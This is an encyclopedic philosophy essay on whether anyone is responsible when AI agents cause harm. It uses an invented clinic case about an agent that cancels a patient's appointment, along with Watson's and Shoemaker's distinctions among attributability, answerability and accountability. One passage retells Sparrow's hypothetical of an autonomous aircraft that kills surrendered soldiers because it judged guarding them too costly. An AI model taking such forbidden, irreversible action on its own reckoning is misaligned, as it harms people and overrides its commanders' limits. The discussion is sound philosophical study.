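# Answerability, Attributability and Accountability for Harms Caused by AI Agents

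## The argument that no one is responsible for what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps, such as sending messages or changing records, with little human review of each one. Sometimes an agent causes a harm that no person intended, foresaw or could have stopped. Some philosophers hold that no one is then responsible. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should be responsible for the harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Others reply that there are several kinds of responsibility, and that a person can lack one kind for a harm while having another. The dispute began in the 2000s over learning machines and autonomous weapons, and it now applies to software that ordinary offices use.

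### The clinic case

In an invented example, a clinic puts an AI agent in charge of its appointment book and tells it to reduce missed appointments. One patient does not reply to the agent's messages, so the agent cancels that patient's follow-up. As a result, doctors find the patient's cancer four months late. Three parties are involved besides the patient: the developer, which built the agent; the deployer, which is the clinic that put it to use; and the overseer, a supervisor who receives the agent's 600 actions each day.

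In version 1, everyone took due care and nobody could have foreseen the cancellation. In version 2, the supervisor received an alert and dismissed it unread. In version 3, a test had shown the developer that the agent treats silence as consent to cancel, and the developer released the agent anyway. The patient loses the same four months in all three versions. In versions 2 and 3 there is an obvious candidate for blame, so the gap argument is mainly about version 1.

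Calling someone responsible can mean several things here. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, which a storm can do as well as a person. Role responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a position, such as the supervisor's duty to review what the agent does. Legal responsibility means that a court can punish someone or make them pay, whether or not they were at fault. Moral responsibility means that others can rightly praise or blame someone for what they did, or call on them to answer for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart deliberately mixed such senses in a 1968 story, which the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* quotes. A sea captain insists that winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship. The courts find him criminally responsible for negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible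 for the deaths.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person could influence what happened in the way responsibility needs. The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) illustrates both with guests who help to break a Ming vase but are not to blame. One guest lacks control because a running child knocks him into the vase. Another opens a door onto it, not knowing that someone has only just put it there and having no reason to suspect it.

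"Should have known" is the difficult part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him, unless he is to blame for it, say because he threw away the instruction booklet without reading it. The supervisor in version 2 is much like a John who threw away the booklet, since they did not know about the cancellation because they had dismissed the alert. Most philosophers think that such culpable ignorance does not fully excuse. Others are stricter, and would blame the supervisor only if they knew what they were risking when they dismissed the alert, or if the lapse resulted from an earlier choice they made knowing the risk. On that view, a supervisor who dismisses alerts purely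 out of habit might escape blame, which would make version 2 more like version 1.

Philosophers also disagree about how exact the foresight has to be. Some require a belief that an event of exactly this kind might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. Nobody at the clinic in version 1 could have foreseen this cancellation, but presumably everybody knew that the agent would get some bookings wrong.

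### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with ordinary machines, whose manuals specify what they will do. An operator who follows the manual takes over both control of the machine and responsibility for it. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. (Version 3 of the clinic case resembles the exploding candle.) A machine that learns during use has no fixed behaviour for a manual to describe. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this.

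Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot predict.
3. Nobody can inspect what a neural network has learned or has failed to learn. People can only test it and watch.
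4. Supervision does not restore control, because the machine is faster than the human expert, or better informed, or works where no expert is available.
5. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which no maker or operator has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias adds that such machines learn by trial and error and that most people would be unwilling to give the machines up. Society therefore has to live with the gap or change its practices.

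Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that people can hardly control or predict systems that learn in real time. The second is that a human is responsible for what an AI system does if and only if people can sufficiently control and predict it. The argument needs only the "only if" part of the second premise. That part is also the most open to doubt, because much depends on what the person has to control. The lift manufacturer could not control what the lift did during that half-hour on the 34th floor, but it could control whether to sell a lift that learns, what to test first and what to tell the buyer.

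Matthias acknowledges this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls that "a different point". In another footnote he dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about the lift in question and so doesn't help settle responsibility. Anyone who thinks that general foresight of harm is enough for responsibility will disagree. The argument is strong if responsibility for a harm requires foreseeing that particular harm, but much weaker if foreseeing the risk is enough.

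### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI system, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system does this for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates who might be held responsible instead.

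The programmer is responsible if the attack resulted from negligence. But if the makers told the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle take on the risk. And a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

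Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire accepts that shells may land off target, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow grants that the officer would likewise be responsible for an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" meant only "unpredictable", but he thinks it means more. The officer's orders influence an autonomous weapon without determining what it does, and if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would be taking the blame for the weapon's decision.

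Sparrow argues that the remaining candidate, the machine, could be held responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that others could pity or regret having caused. He believes that no machine will meet this standard, though he does not try to prove it. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be fully responsible.

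Sparrow then adds the premise that fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. Since nobody can be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause, he concludes that using them is wrong. An army could declare the officer responsible, but that would be unfair to the officer.

Sparrow's argument applies to version 1 if the developer takes the programmer's place and the clinic takes the officer's. Its weak step is the claim that the officer is not responsible. That claim depends on the sense in which the weapon "could" do otherwise, which Sparrow admits remains "somewhat mysterious". If the cancelled follow-up is like a stray shell, the clinic remains responsible for having used the agent, as an officer does for having fired the shell. The two arguments support each other less than they seem to, because Matthias treats the operator's inability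 to predict the machine as enough to remove responsibility, while Sparrow accepts that a commander can be responsible for a weapon whose exact effects are unpredictable.

### What today's AI agents change

Some of these premises are more plausible now than when Matthias and Sparrow wrote. A lift can do little worse than keep people waiting, whereas an agent with access to a clinic's messages and records can combine its permissions in ways that nobody listed in advance, while pursuing a goal stated in a few words. Opacity also remains a problem. Lang and colleagues point out that the makers of a neural network that screens mammograms can measure its error rate without being able to say why it labels a given image as cancer. The premise about supervision looks stronger too, since six hundred actions in an eight-hour day leave the clinic's supervisor at most 48 seconds to check each one. Matthias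 made a related point about a machine for diagnosing lung cancer in places with no pathologist, which nobody would need if a human expert could check every result.

Matthias's case rested mainly on the premise about learning, which has since weakened. Agents built on language models do not usually retrain themselves while they work. Their instructions, stored notes and the records they look up change, but the underlying model typically stays the same between releases. A developer can therefore test the same model that the clinic will run, which is how the developer in version 3 came to know about the silence problem. Tests cover only some situations, and the model can still surprise people in a new one. Even so, the excuse that the system changed after it left the developer is less available than it was to the lift maker.

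Those who deploy a present-day agent also partly choose how much control they keep over it. The clinic could have withheld permission to cancel, or required a person to approve each cancellation. Sparrow expected armies to drop human approval because in air combat a human decision may come too late. The clinic is under no comparable pressure, since a cancellation can wait a few hours. If the clinic lacked control because it had given it up, that does not obviously excuse the clinic.

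Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm that copied itself much faster than he had expected. Because worms were new then, he was arguably not negligent. Nobody would accept that excuse today. Each published case of an agent misreading silence makes it less likely that the next clinic's situation will match version 1.

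### Many hands

People often confuse the gap with the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one stands out as responsible. The standard example in computing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator missed an overdose because she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Many people were each partly at fault, and no single fault would necessarily have been fatal without the others.

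Each problem can occur without the other. If one person had built, deployed and supervised the clinic's agent, there would be no problem of many hands. But if that person took every care and still could not have foreseen the cancellation, whatever gap there was in version 1 would remain. Conversely, a patient could miss a follow-up because ten people were each a little careless with a paper diary, with no learning machine involved.

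In practice, scattered fault and the absence of fault tend to occur together. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, lists the people who might have a part in a single self-driving vehicle crash: software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. He concludes that such cases have too many responsible people rather than too few. Trystan Goetze, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, notes that even where several people in an organisation meet the conditions for responsibility to some degree, each one's share may be so small that it is hard to say who should fairly face corrective action. The remedies differ, however. Scattered fault calls for better records and clearer roles, but records cannot reveal fault where there was none.

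### An absence and a need

Even if the argument succeeds and nobody is responsible in version 1, that alone does not create a responsibility gap, as one of Matthias's own examples shows. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, despite a 20-minute radio delay and a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, society bears the loss, and nothing seems morally wrong with that.

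A responsibility gap also requires an unmet demand for responsibility. Da Silva (2024), in the survey *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign to people and the amount that someone should bear according to robust intuitions. The mismatch can be partial, as when someone is slightly at fault for something terrible. There is no gap if the demand is misplaced, as when a person whose house was destroyed by a storm looks for someone to hold responsible, even though others did all they reasonably could to limit the damage. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting and no human being can be blamed for it, but they deny that any such case exists.

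Matthias spends most of his effort arguing that no one is responsible. He relies largely on "our sense of justice" to support the claim that someone needs to be. Sparrow gives reasons for that claim. He writes that killing enemies without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, and that nobody can prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify who is responsible for them. But these reasons concern war, in which people set out to kill. The clinic set out to treat people, so something else has to explain why version 1 differs from a flood that destroys the appointment book.

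One explanation comes from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, as reported by Da Silva. A gap arises when a "minimal agent", something that can act without being a moral agent, does something for which no one is responsible, although a human who did the same would be. A flood is not a minimal agent, so it creates no such gap. A receptionist who cancelled the follow-up because the patient had not replied would have known what they were doing and could have telephoned the patient. The clinic has replaced someone who would have been responsible with something that, on most views, cannot be. This makes sense of the feeling that a person is missing, but the feeling may not be justified. The receptionist would be responsible because of what they knew and could do, and in version 1 nobody had that knowledge or ability.

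The argument also leaves open what a responsible person is needed for. Matthias first describes a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or who is rightly subject to resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. He then requires control for both and never separates them again. Sparrow argues that the machine can't be responsible because nobody could punish it, but he also says that grieving relatives are entitled to learn who is responsible and what their reasons were. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write only about blame.

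A lack of control would make resentment unfair, but it is much less clear why it would excuse the clinic from explaining to the patient why it bought the agent and let it cancel appointments without asking anyone. Philosophers distinguish attributability (an act reflects on a person's character or values), answerability (others can properly ask for the person's reasons) and accountability (the person is open to blame or sanction). Which of these does the gap argument show to be missing in version 1?

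## Attributability and accountability

The argument that nobody is responsible in version 1 of the clinic case depends on the claim that nobody had control. So it matters which kinds of responsibility require control, and why. Philosophers who distinguish these kinds usually start from Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996). Watson thinks that people ordinarily conflate two kinds of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability, and that a lack of control undermines each in a different way.

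### Watson's two faces

Watson builds on an anecdote of Peter van Inwagen's, quoted in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (Smith, 2006). A colleague of van Inwagen's claimed not to believe in moral responsibility, but when someone stole some of the colleague's books, he said, "That was a shoddy thing to do." Van Inwagen took the remark as proof that the colleague did believe in moral responsibility. Watson disagrees. Anyone who calls the theft shoddy judges that the thief cares little about decent standards, and must therefore think that the theft was the thief's own act. But they need not think that anyone is entitled to rebuke the thief, so the colleague could consistently think badly of thieves while denying that they deserve reproach.

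Conduct is attributable to a person when it comes from ends and values that the person has adopted, and so shows what they value. Attributability supports judgments of virtue and vice, such as that someone is generous or callous. Watson calls these judgments "aretaic", after the Greek word for excellence. Control matters to these judgments only indirectly. If a hypnotist makes someone insult a friend, nobody should think worse of the speaker, because the insult shows nothing about the speaker's values.

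Accountability concerns the demands people make of one another and the adverse responses that follow when someone fails to comply. Because those responses can hurt, they raise a question of fairness that a low opinion of someone does not. According to The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's notes on Watson's essay, Watson's principle is that sanctions are unfair unless people have "a reasonable opportunity to avoid incurring them". A person can have that opportunity by being able to meet the standard, or by having been able to avoid the position in which it applies. *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (Levy, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who harms patients through lack of skill. If the doctor took the job knowing what skills it required, "I was not capable of doing better" is no excuse.

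The clinic could also have stayed out, by keeping a receptionist instead of using the agent. Whether that makes a sanction fair in version 1 depends on what others were entitled to demand of the clinic. The clinic took due care, so there is nothing to sanction if that was all they could demand. If they could demand that no sick patient ever lose a follow-up, the clinic failed and could have avoided failing. That demand seems too strict to justify blame, though. The unskilled doctor knew what the job required, whereas the clinic knew only that the agent would get some bookings wrong, as receptionists also do.

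Attributability and accountability come apart in someone whose bad values are fully their own but who had little chance of acquiring better ones. The philosopher Susan Wolf invented such a person, JoJo, whose story the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells. JoJo's father, an evil dictator, raises him to become the same kind of sadistic tyrant. JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects, and he is happy to be the sort of person who does this. His cruelty is attributable to him, since it expresses exactly what he values. But his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong, and Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible. On Watson's account, the upbringing is a reason to moderate the blame, and JoJo is still cruel. (His subjects may still overthrow him, because they can do that in self-defence without blaming him.)

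David Shoemaker connects attributability and accountability with different things that people care about in one another, as Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's 2015 book of the same name, explains. Attributability depends on the quality of a person's character, meaning their commitments and what they care about, and the fitting responses are forms of admiration or disdain. Accountability depends on the quality of their regard for others, and the fitting responses are forms of gratitude or anger. (Shoemaker's third kind, answerability, depends on the quality of a person's judgments.)

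Shoemaker's version also allows accountability without attributability, because a person can act on a whim that shows disregard for someone else without reflecting their own character. If the supervisor in version 2 had read every alert for years and dismissed this one on a whim, the patient could reasonably be angry, but "careless" would be a poor description of the supervisor. If the supervisor had dismissed most alerts unread, both the anger and the description would be reasonable.

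### Blame as resentment, and when it is fair

Shoemaker's emphasis on regard comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which has shaped most later work on blame. Strawson began by observing that people care very much about the attitudes others' actions show. An accidental injury may hurt as much as one inflicted out of contempt, but it is natural to resent someone only for the contemptuous injury. On this view, resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, and it expresses a demand for proper regard. Blaming someone means responding to them in this way, which goes beyond noting that they fell short of a standard.

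Strawson's account explains why some pleas work. A person who shows that the injury was unforeseen and accidental has an excuse, because the injury did not express a lack of regard. Other people, such as young children, are exempt because nobody can reasonably demand better of them. In version 1, the clinic's staff and the developer are ordinary adults of whom others can demand a great deal, so none of them is exempt. They can escape blame only if they have an excuse.

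R. Jay Wallace, in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), tried to say when blame of this kind is justified. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. To hold people responsible is to respond to their wrongs with resentment, indignation and the treatment that goes with them.
2. These responses can harm the people who receive them, so they have to be fair.
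3. They are fair only towards people who can grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour in the light of those reasons.
4. Even towards such people they are unfair when the person did nothing wrong, or did not intend to do anything wrong.

The ability in step 3 is a general one. Someone who speaks French does not lose that ability by making a mistake, and someone who can act on moral reasons does not lose that ability by ignoring them once. Wallace intends this to answer the worry that nobody could ever have acted otherwise than they did. Step 4 covers someone who drops a valuable vase because there is no other way to stop a fainting person from cracking their skull, and it also covers the clinic in version 1. It does not obviously cover the supervisor in version 2, who did not intend to harm the patient but did intentionally dismiss an alert that it was their job to read.

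Williams doubts that fairness is the only or even the main norm governing blame, and suggests respect for persons and concern for the moral community as others. He also mentions the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's more basic objection that it is a mistake to treat blame as a burden that people distribute fairly or unfairly. The objection has some force when blame is not expressed. In *Holding others responsible*, Macnamara (2009) asks whether unexpressed resentment counts as holding another person responsible at all. As Talbert points out, people are also angry with the dead, though the dead cannot suffer from it. If the patient in version 1 resents the clinic but never mentions it, the clinic bears no burden, and it is hard to see what would be unfair.

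But silent resentment can be mistaken even when it is not unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of recent theories on which resentment includes thoughts about its target, such as that the person showed too little concern, and is fitting only if those thoughts are true. In version 1 they would be false because everyone took due care, so the case against blaming anyone there does not need Wallace's premise that blame is a burden. That premise matters more in a case like JoJo's, where the thought would be true because he does lack concern for others.

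### Is a judgment of character too shallow to be responsibility?

Wolf would object that attributability is not a form of moral responsibility. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she criticises "real self" views, on which people are responsible for whatever expresses their deepest values. She argues that these views describe only a superficial responsibility, which earthquakes, defective tyres and dogs can also have. A tyre is responsible for an accident in this sense if its defect caused the accident. Holding someone morally responsible is more serious, and Wolf thinks it is justified only if the person was able to form their values in the light of what is true and good.

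Smith illustrates superficial assessment with a hearing test she failed at school as a child. She fell below a standard that most of her classmates met, and she was mortified, but nobody could have reproached her for it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this sort of assessment grading. Wolf objects that on real self views we can only grade people, so calling someone "callous" would be the same kind of verdict as calling them "hard of hearing".

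Watson replies that people act on their values and express them in what they do, whereas a tyre's defect merely causes things. Adopting an end means taking a stand, which includes being ready to defend it. A tyre takes no stand, and a child with poor hearing has not taken one on hearing. Someone who calls a thief shoddy is criticising the position the thief has taken on other people's property. This difference seems enough to separate judgments of character from mere grading. It does not show that JoJo deserves resentment, and Watson does not say that it does. He concedes to Wolf that accountability requires more.

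Williams points out that Wolf's own requirement also has an awkward consequence. The less able people are to appreciate moral reasons, the worse they tend to behave, so the people whom others most need to hold responsible would be the least responsible. A racist who is unmoved by every egalitarian argument might have an excuse, as Wolf's view implies, or might have an especially deep-seated vice. It is hard to tell which, because nobody has a good test for whether someone could have been persuaded.

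Levy raises a related objection to philosophers who hold that people are responsible for whatever expresses their attitudes. He thinks these philosophers cannot distinguish a bad person from a blameworthy one. His main example is Phineas Gage, a sober and hardworking man who became dissolute and antisocial after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that a permanent change of this kind gives a person a new character, and that they are responsible for it if they do not reject it. Levy replies that Gage may have been disagreeable, but that it would be absurd to blame him for the effects of his injury.

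Levy then imagines a neuroscientist who changes a man's character for the worse and may or may not change it back. If permanence matters, whether the man is blameworthy today depends on whether she reverses the operation tomorrow, and so perhaps on whether her fridge preserves the brain tissue she removed. Levy says responsibility surely cannot depend on that.

Watson's essay came out nine years before Levy's paper, so it doesn't answer Levy directly, but it suggests an answer. Gage's conduct after the accident may be attributable to him even though blaming him would be unfair, because he had no reasonable opportunity to avoid becoming the person he became. The fridge example is also less of a problem on this view. Whether a man has become callous or is only going through a callous spell plausibly depends on whether the change lasts, even though whether he deserves resentment does not. Levy's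 examples therefore fit Watson's distinction fairly well, and Levy himself allows that his contrast between two theories of responsibility seems to map neatly onto it.

They still disagree about whether attributability counts as responsibility. Levy would say that it is only an assessment of someone's qualities. Watson complicates the dispute by using "blame" for both faces of responsibility, so that calling the theft shoddy already blames the thief in one sense. If "blame" covers only resentment, indignation and reproach, Levy is right that a bad character is not enough for it. Smith rejects the division into two kinds altogether. For the clinic case, the label matters less than the difference between the conditions for attributability and those for accountability, since it is sensible to ask what a developer's conduct shows about its values whether or not the answer counts as a finding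 of responsibility.

### What a release decision discloses about a company

The developer and the clinic are organisations, and it is not obvious that an organisation has values to disclose. In a passage that Macnamara quotes, Watson's general description of responsibility includes groups: "an individual (or group) is responsible to others for something". But he explains attributability through the ends that an individual adopts, so applying it to a company requires further argument.

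If the managers read the test result, understood it and released version 3 of the agent anyway because a delay would cost too much, the release shows that the company cares more about its launch date than about patients. If they wrongly believed that every clinic would turn the cancellation feature off, the release shows bad judgment more than indifference. If an engineer recorded the result in a database that no manager opens, nobody ranked the launch above the patients, but a release process that doesn't require anyone to read the safety tests still shows that the company has little interest in what they find.

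So people can infer a company's priorities from a release only if they know something about what information the decision-makers had, which alternatives they considered and what the consequences of waiting would have been. Repeated decisions also help reveal those priorities. A single release with a known fault might be a blunder. If the company repeatedly delays releases for faults that would annoy its customers but never for faults that would hurt only patients, the pattern is much harder to dismiss as a mistake, whatever its published principles on safety.

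Sceptics are often right that the priorities belong to the managers, and that "the company is callous" is shorthand for a fact about them. But this reading fails when a company's decisions together form a position that no member would defend. Suppose three managers have agreed to delay the release if the fault is serious and a fix after release would come too late. They vote as follows.

| | Is the fault serious? | Would a later fix come too late? | Delay the release? |
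|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager votes consistently. By majority, however, the company has accepted that the fault is serious and that a later fix would come too late, yet decided to release. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. The company's record looks callous even though none of the three managers is callous.

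Wolf's charge of shallowness has more force against companies than against people. The first time this company's voting procedure goes wrong, it seems right to say that the company has a fault, as a tyre with a bad seam does, and not a vice. Unlike a tyre, though, a company can review itself. Its managers can notice that the votes do not add up, change the procedure, write down which considerations take priority and defend the result to outsiders. If they notice the inconsistency and keep the procedure because it gets products out on time, the company has adopted that way of deciding as its own. It then has something close enough to a character for attributability, even though it has no feelings. If a company cannot review itself in this way, it is better to talk about the individual managers.

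A judgment about the company does not automatically apply to the people in it. The engineer who ran the test in version 3 may have argued against the release, and the developer's recklessness is not evidence against the engineer. The managers can still be judged individually, even though the company can be judged too.

Accountability is harder to apply to companies. A company can in a way meet Wallace's condition, because it employs people who understand moral reasons and can stop a release because of them. Shoemaker's conditions are harder for a company to meet. Regard, in his sense, requires the ability either to treat another person's perspective as a source of reasons or to feel what that person feels. A complaints department can do the first on a company's behalf, but only individual employees can do the second. On Shoemaker's account, an angry person also demands that the wrongdoer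 take in what they have done. A company can apologise and change its practice, but it is disputable whether that counts as taking in what it has done.

Sanctioning a company can also harm people outside it. If a regulator fines the clinic, next year's patients may wait longer for appointments, though they had no opportunity to avoid the fine. That would be unfair to them under Watson's principle, even if the clinic thoroughly deserved the fine. Fines may have other justifications, but this unfairness is a reason to look for the people in the company who made the decision.

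In version 1, by contrast, neither notion applies to much. Buying the agent is attributable to the clinic, and shows that it wanted fewer missed appointments and was willing to let software cancel some appointments. A patient might think less of the clinic for that. But the cancellation of this patient's follow-up did not express anyone's view about whether she should be seen, and since everyone took due care, no one showed the indifference that would make resentment fitting.

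### "Accountability" in AI governance

People who write about AI governance often use "accountability" to mean a need to explain or give an account, rather than openness to blame. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, reviewed a range of policy documents and academic classifications and concluded that this need is the core of each conception of accountability. They ask who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and through what mechanism, and none of these questions mentions resentment.

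Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, separates the meanings of accountability using two terms from the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Forensic accountability concerns who deserves blame or owes redress for a bad event in the past, and Lechterman counts Watson's notion as a version of it. Agent accountability arises when one party delegates power to another and then checks how the other has used it. ("Agent" here means someone who acts on another's behalf, such as an employee or a minister, not an AI agent.) Agent accountability does not presuppose wrongdoing, since even an employee who has done excellent work owes the employer a report. It is usually called public accountability when the party that must report is an office or a firm and the body it reports to can question it and impose consequences.

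Lechterman illustrates the resulting confusion with the World Bank. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found it remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics can both be right and still keep arguing, because neither side says which of these groups it means.

For Watson, a person has to be responsible for an act, in the sense of attributability, before it makes sense to ask whether others may hold them accountable for it. Some writers on computing also reverse this order. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work Lechterman discusses, holds that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did without being responsible for it themselves. She need not be contradicting Watson, because she uses "accountable" in a different sense.

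In version 1, the clinic is accountable in the governance sense if a health regulator can require it to explain the cancellation, but it is not accountable in Watson's sense, because it violated no demand whose breach would justify resentment. In version 3, if no regulator can question the developer about the release, the developer is not accountable in the governance sense but is still open to blame.

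Claims about gaps are ambiguous in the same way. Lechterman says that an accountability gap can arise when the parties disagree about who owes an account to whom, or when they agree but no one gives the account. A government could close that sort of gap for the clinic by appointing a regulator and specifying what clinics have to report, but this would not make anyone in version 1 blameworthy.

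## Answerability

A patient who learns that software cancelled her follow-up may want to know why the clinic let a program cancel appointments and why nobody telephoned her, even if she doesn't want anyone punished. People are answerable when they are open to such questions and expected to justify what they did. Philosophers disagree about when these questions are appropriate, and therefore about what anyone in version 1 of the clinic case has to answer for.

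### What people can justify

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon ties responsibility to judgments about reasons. A belief or an intention, unlike a headache, normally depends on what someone takes to be a reason for it, so others can ask them to justify it. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) turns this idea into a general test, under which people are morally responsible for whatever others could "in principle" ask them to justify, which means whatever reflects their judgments about what matters. Height fails this test because nobody can justify their height, and someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most be asking for a cause.

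Smith applies the test to deliberate choices and also to most attitudes, what people tend to notice and many of the things they forget, because these usually reflect what people take seriously. People can be answerable even if they did not think about their reasons at the time or do not remember them now. So the supervisor in version 2, who dismisses alerts out of habit, can still be asked to explain why, since the habit reflects a judgment that alerts rarely matter. This holds even though some philosophers would excuse the supervisor from blame.

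Someone can be answerable for something without having done wrong. The clinic is answerable for the colour of its waiting room, though probably nobody objects to it. On Smith's account, criticism is legitimate only if what someone is answerable for also violates a moral norm.

Scanlon has since changed his mind about part of this. Smith notes that by 2008 he had backed away from treating moral criticism as an implicit demand for justification. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, recommends starting from a specific moral reaction and asking what has to be true for that reaction to be appropriate, because "blame" covers too many different things. The same method suits demands for reasons. A question usually burdens a person less than a fine or a public rebuke does, so the argument that it is unfair to sanction people for what they could not avoid has less force against merely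 asking them something. (Scanlon thinks that even blame does not require control, but nobody has to go that far to accept this.)

### Shoemaker on quality of judgment

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) objected that Scanlon's approach conflates attributability with answerability and ignores the importance of accountability. Smith replied in a paper with the same main title, defending answerability as the only kind of moral responsibility.

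Shoemaker's 2015 book defines answerability more narrowly than Smith does. As Talbert explains, the person must have acted for reasons and also be able to compare them with the reasons for doing otherwise, so that others can ask why they did this *instead of* not doing it. Others can fittingly respond with approval or disapproval, and the person with pride or regret. Regret involves wishing one had acted otherwise, which makes little sense for someone who could not have seen any reason to do so.

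This requirement separates answerability from attributability and accountability. A psychopath's cruelty can reflect his character and deserve disdain, but if he cannot see other people's interests as reasons, he cannot answer for disregarding them. Shoemaker suggests that some people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum can compare reasons well but have impaired empathy, and so are answerable without being accountable. Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities may be accountable without being answerable. Criticising their moral judgment may be out of place, but demanding that they feel what they have done to someone can be fitting. Talbert is not fully convinced about the psychopath, because most people who call someone cruel partly disapprove of the judgments that person tends to make.

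Whoever is right about the psychopath, the comparative question is worth asking the clinic. The clinic can easily explain that it bought the agent to reduce missed appointments. It is harder to explain why it let the agent cancel follow-ups by itself instead of having a receptionist approve each cancellation. The clinic's answer will show whether anyone considered the alternative. If nobody did, the managers are still answerable, because they were able to see the reasons for requiring approval.

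### Duff on answering before blame

R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, treats answering as the first of two stages. The second is liability, which covers moral blame as well as criminal conviction. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, he gives the example of a car owner who comes home to find the car badly damaged and a man who admits to having driven into it. The owner should not blame the man straight away but can expect an explanation, and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. The man might be justified because he swerved to avoid a small boy, or excused because his steering failed although he had looked after his car. Either answer would block the move to liability.

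A driver who hits a car may offer a justification or an excuse, but it can be inadequate. Swerving to avoid a snail does not justify hitting the car, and a steering failure does not excuse a driver who never had the steering checked. Both replies accept that the driver must answer for the damage. Someone who says that another person was driving, or that an unforeseeable fit had left them unconscious, denies having anything to answer for. Similarly, in a criminal trial, once the prosecution has proved that the defendant intentionally wounded someone, the defendant must answer for it, and may do so by pointing to evidence of self-defence.

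The order of the stages also requires people who hold someone answerable to be ready to listen to the answer, as the chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* points out. A patient who has already decided that the clinic was careless is accusing it, even if she phrases the accusation as a question.

Duff adds that holding someone answerable creates a presumption that they are to blame, which they can defeat with a good answer. Kiener's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* describes a weaker notion, on which answerability is at most an obligation to explain one's conduct and implies no liability to blame. The weaker notion suits version 1 better. Drivers who hit parked cars have usually been careless, so a presumption against them is reasonable. A late diagnosis is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because diagnoses come late for many reasons. Whether to presume fault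 seems to depend on how often fault causes that type of harm. The clinic can owe the patient an explanation even if no one presumes it did wrong.

What people answer for afterwards also depends on what they were responsible for beforehand. Duff (2005), in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, calls these retrospective and prospective responsibilities. A parent answers for a child's truancy only because it was the parent's job to make sure the child went to school. Lecturers answer to colleagues for their own teaching, but not for their religion unless it affects their academic work. Every responsibility is for something and to someone, and both depend on the practice in which people hold each other responsible.

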